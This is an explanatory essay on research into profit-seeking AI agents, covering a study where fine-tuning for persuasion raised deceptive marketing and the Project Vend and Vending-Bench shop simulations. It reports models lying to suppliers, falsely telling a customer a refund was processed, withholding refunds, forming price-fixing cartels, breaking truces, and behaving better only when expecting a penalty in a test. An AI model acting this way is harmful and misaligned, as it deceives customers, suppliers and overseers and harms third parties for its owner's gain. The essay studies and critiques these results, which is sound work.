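In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each task used 1,024 real products, candidates or stories for training and another 1,024 for testing.

The model wrote two versions for each item. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then played 20 characters, such as Dorothy from The Wizard of Oz, drawn from a set of short biographies. Each character read both versions, gave their thoughts and picked one.

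El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the version that most of the audience chose, discards the other, and applies the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss to the winner. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each of the 20 characters thought:

loss = −log p(winner | item) − λ Σᵢ log p(thoughtsᵢ | item, both versions)

El and Zou set λ to 1. The characters' thoughts may show which part of a winning pitch persuaded them, which their votes alone do not.

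Neither method asks for lies, and the sales instructions told the model to stay true to the product description. But selection alone can spread false claims. Suppose that 2% of a model's pitches contain one, and that such a pitch beats an honest one 60% of the time (the numbers are invented). Both pitches are false in 0.04% of pairs and exactly one is false in 3.92%, so the share of winners with a false claim is

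0.04% + 0.6 × 3.92% ≈ 2.4%

A model trained on the winning pitches would learn to make false claims a fifth more often. The simulated shoppers saw only the pitches, so they could not catch invented details. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, a detail that was not in the product description.

### More sales and more deception

GPT-4o checked the test answers. For sales, it checked whether a pitch involved conduct that US consumer law would probably treat as unfair or deceptive. For campaign statements and posts, "disinformation" meant any figure that wasn't in the source text. Other checks covered populist language and encouragement of dangerous or illegal behaviour.

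El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods:

| Model and method | Choices won against the untrained model | Deceptive pitches before | Deceptive pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
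| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

Two equally persuasive models would each win 50% of sales, so "6.3% more sales" means 6.3 percentage points above an even split. Every shopper had to buy one of the two products, so the whole gain came from the competitor. If the competitor trains its model too, both sellers return to about 50% but shoppers read more false claims, which is the race to the bottom that El and Zou warn about.

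The 14% rise amounts to about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024. In two of the three checks run with GPT-4o, the measured rate of deception was the same before and after training. Qwen's pitches became more deceptive but sold hardly any better. These results alone are weak evidence that deception helps sales.

Other results are stronger. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Llama with text feedback won 57.1% of choices, and the share of its pitches that were deceptive rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, increasing in all three checks. Qwen's posts for the original audience won 57.5% of choices, and the share with unsupported figures rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Populist language increased in both models with both methods and both audiences.

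But some kinds of misconduct became less common. Llama's posts contained fewer unsupported figures after training with text feedback (5.53%, down from 7.78%) and still won 52.4% of choices. Misconduct rose in 18 of 20 comparisons with the original audience but in only 13 of 20 with the demographic audience, where encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell on average. El and Zou suggest that exaggeration and populism appeal to almost everyone, while the appeal of other tactics depends more on the audience.

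The rates are low, but sellers can use such models at a very large scale. If a retailer made a million pitches, an increase of 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points would mean roughly 3,000 to 11,000 more deceptive ones. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's commercial service, OpenAI rejected the election data as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media data.

### The shopkeeper that gave away its stock

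In 2025, an agent told to make a profit did not become ruthless. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, included "Your task is to generate profits".

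Claudius lost money. When someone offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave one away. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes, then into applying the codes to prices it had already quoted. When an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

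Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a second attempt with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and it had better tools for research and keeping track of customers. Anthropic also gave it a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions.

Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. If an item costs the shop $14 and sells for $20, a 25% discount still makes a $1 profit, but a full refund loses $14 if the customer keeps the item. Anthropic suspects the business began to make money despite Cash, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

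Procedures helped more. Anthropic instructed Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product, and Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer but more realistic delivery times. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, though some of the improvement may also have come from customers growing tired of haggling. The agents were still easy to mislead. Both were ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

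This was a failure of direct alignment. The owner stated a clear goal, but Claudius served whoever was talking to it. Anthropic suspects that the models acted like "a friend who just wants to be nice" because they were trained to be helpful. That is plausible, since training on users' approval can also make a chatbot flatter them, but Anthropic didn't compare them with a model that lacked helpfulness training. After the first phase, Anthropic suggested that reinforcement learning could eventually reward sound business decisions instead.

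### Told to do whatever it takes

Before Project Vend, Andon Labs built the simulation *Vending-Bench* (2025) to test whether an agent could stay coherent over a long series of simple tasks. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers may try to exploit the agent, and the score is an average over five runs. TechFeed reports that each run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and that only the final bank balance counts. *Claude Opus 4.6* (Manthorpe, 2026) reports that the instructions tell the agent to do "whatever it takes" to maximise that balance.

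In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017.59, beating the previous record of $5,478.16, set by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports these figures and that the model falsely told a customer it had processed a refund. Inc. describes the model offering a customer $3.50 back and then reconsidering.

Claude World, which retells Andon Labs' findings, quotes the model's review of the year. Under "Refund Avoidance", the model wrote that not paying refunds had saved hundreds of dollars. The model also told a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it was buying from their competitors. The supplier cut its price by 40%.

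The price-fixing took place in a separate contest, Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents each run a vending machine and can message each other. Opus 4.6 persuaded all three of its rivals to fix prices. Futurism also reports that Opus 4.6 sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later, and that it sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors who had run short. The record balance of $8,017.59 came from a test without rivals, so none of this can explain it.

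### Models from later in 2026

Later models differed widely in both profit and conduct:

| Model | Financial result | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April) | Lost to GPT-5.5 in the Arena | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | Beat Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in the Arena | Accepted no price-fixing in five runs against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Well below earlier Opus models | Some price-fixing, no other deception found |
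| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Below Opus 4.7 alone, last in the Arena | Started price-fixing, lied to a supplier |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | $11,182 alone, about $7,000 in the Arena | Invented quotes from suppliers, broke 11 truces |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | About $7,400 in the Arena | Proposed a minimum price, then undercut it |

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped publicise the April results, citing Andon Labs. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports him saying that GPT-5.5 had won with clean tactics. Altman had an obvious interest in saying so, but Andon Labs' later results also favour GPT-5.5.

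Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered presenting it as "market stabilization". But it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids the misconduct that is easiest to detect. The model might also have refused because insurance fraud is more familiar as a crime than an email about prices.

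Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against it, but later proposed similar arrangements, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The model paid customers a total of $8.54 across six Arena runs. It also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for the Chinese model Kimi K3. The broken truces are harder to judge, because breaking a promise to keep prices high deceives a competitor but also lowers the price for shoppers.

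News reports sometimes mixed up the two tests. Opus 5's record $11,182 was its average balance when it ran a machine alone, with no rivals to make deals with, and it came second in the Arena. But Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* says that it made the $11,182 by lying and breaking deals.

### Serving the customer, serving the owner

Claudius gave customers the owner's money, while Opus 4.6 raised the owner's balance at the expense of customers, suppliers and competitors. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, Opus 4.6 was directly but not socially aligned. Its lies to suppliers also seem to go against Anthropic's published rules, under which Claude should be honest with the other side when it negotiates.

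An unpaid refund of $3.50 only moves $3.50 from the customer to the owner. Price-fixing can cost customers more than the sellers gain. In one Arena run described in Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 joined a cartel and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. Suppose that a drink costs the sellers $1, that they had charged $2 and sold 100, and that at $2.68 they sell 80 (only the 34% is real):

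profit before: 100 × $1.00 = $100

profit after: 80 × $1.68 = $134.40

The sellers gain $34.40. The 80 remaining buyers pay $54.40 more, and 20 people go without a drink they would have bought for $2.

A real owner might not want the agent to fix prices or withhold refunds. The score covers only the simulated year, but a price-fixing case or a bad reputation can come later. If a regular customer brings in $1 of profit a week and stops coming over an unpaid refund of $3.50, the owner is worse off after four weeks. In Gabriel's terms, an agent that does "whatever it takes" follows the owner's instruction, but perhaps not the owner's intention. Some owners, though, would know the risks and want the price-fixing anyway.

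### Simulated buyers, AI judges and the suspicion of a game

El and Zou's shoppers were one language model playing different people, and that model may be biased toward a certain style of writing. To check this, El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products. The participants chose the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to the simulated result. El and Zou treated every choice as independent, although the same people and products appear many times, so the true uncertainty is larger than they calculated. The test also measured only which pitch people preferred. Real shoppers can return a product that turns out not to be silicone and leave a bad review, which would make false claims less profitable.

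The AI judge is a smaller problem. GPT-4o's labels matched a human check on 18 of 20 sales pitches, and both errors were deceptive pitches it missed. But the disinformation check uses a loose definition. It covers a post that reports 80 deaths when the article gave at least 78, and it would also cover a correct figure that the article left out.

Vending-Bench can measure an agent's balance without a judge, but the evidence of misconduct depends on Andon Labs' reading of very long transcripts. Striking quotations can show that a model misbehaved, but they don't show how often. The counts of cartels and broken truces are more useful, though they come from a handful of runs.

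The most serious doubt about the shop simulations is that the models often recognized them as simulations. Bluffing at poker doesn't make someone dishonest in business, and an agent told to win at any cost might reasonably treat the other players as opponents in a game. Some of the models' reasoning supports this interpretation. Opus 4.8 wrote that the simulation allowed competitors to coordinate prices by message, and Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real.

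An agent in a real shop, like one in a simulation, sees little except text, so it could mistake real customers for simulated ones. An agent in a test can also harm real systems, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. GPT-5.5 showed that a model can win the game without joining a cartel.

Awareness of the test could also make a model look better than it is. Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, the model seemed to be avoiding a penalty in the simulation, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had often given ethical reasons. A model that behaves well only to avoid a penalty may behave worse where it expects none.

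Evidence from real shops would be more conclusive. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven real vending machines run by AI agents in company offices. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that the project has since expanded to AI-run stores and cafes. The agents in Project Vend were too generous rather than too ruthless, but they ran on older models and their instructions did not include the phrase "whatever it takes".

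### What honesty costs

El and Zou included an honesty rule in their models' instructions throughout, but false claims in sales pitches still became more common on average. The rule may have helped keep the rates below 4%, but the study had no version without it for comparison, so its effect is unknown.

Their figures do show that honesty would have cost little in sales. After training with text feedback, 2.6% of Llama's pitches were deceptive and it won 55.9% of choices. Even if the deceptive pitches had won every time, the honest ones must have won about

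(55.9% − 2.6%) / (100% − 2.6%) ≈ 54.7%

So removing the deceptive pitches would have reduced the 5.9-percentage-point gain from training by at most about 1.2 points. The calculation relies on GPT-4o's count of deceptive pitches, but missing a few would not change it much. Most of the pitches' persuasiveness did not come from deception, and a seller could probably keep most of the gain by discarding deceptive winners before training on the rest. El and Zou suggest using such checks during training but did not test this. They warn that no single check catches every kind of misconduct.

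It is less clear how much better conduct reduces shop agents' earnings. Opus 4.8 is the closest test of better conduct through training, and it earned much less than Opus 4.7. But it also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, accepted supplier prices roughly twice as high, and often left its machine mostly empty. It did much better when Andon Labs reduced how much it could reason, which suggests that much of the drop in earnings had nothing to do with honesty. The same training may have made it both more honest and more trusting, but the results can't show that.

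Other comparisons don't show that honesty consistently reduces earnings either. Fable 5 colluded more than Opus 4.8 but finished behind it in the Arena, while Opus 5 engaged in serious misconduct and had the highest balance when run on its own. The refunds Opus 4.6 left unpaid were worth less than $1,000 by its own account. If that run was typical, it could have paid them all and still beaten Gemini 3 Pro by more than $1,500.

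*AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a larger vending simulation, points out that a final result alone reveals little about why an agent succeeded. Some newer simulations trace gains and losses to individual actions. With that information, Andon Labs could work out how much of a balance came from lies, unpaid refunds and price-fixing. It could also run the same model under its current instructions, with and without an added rule against deception and price-fixing. The difference in profit would be the cost of the rule for that model, and the transcripts would show whether the model had obeyed it.
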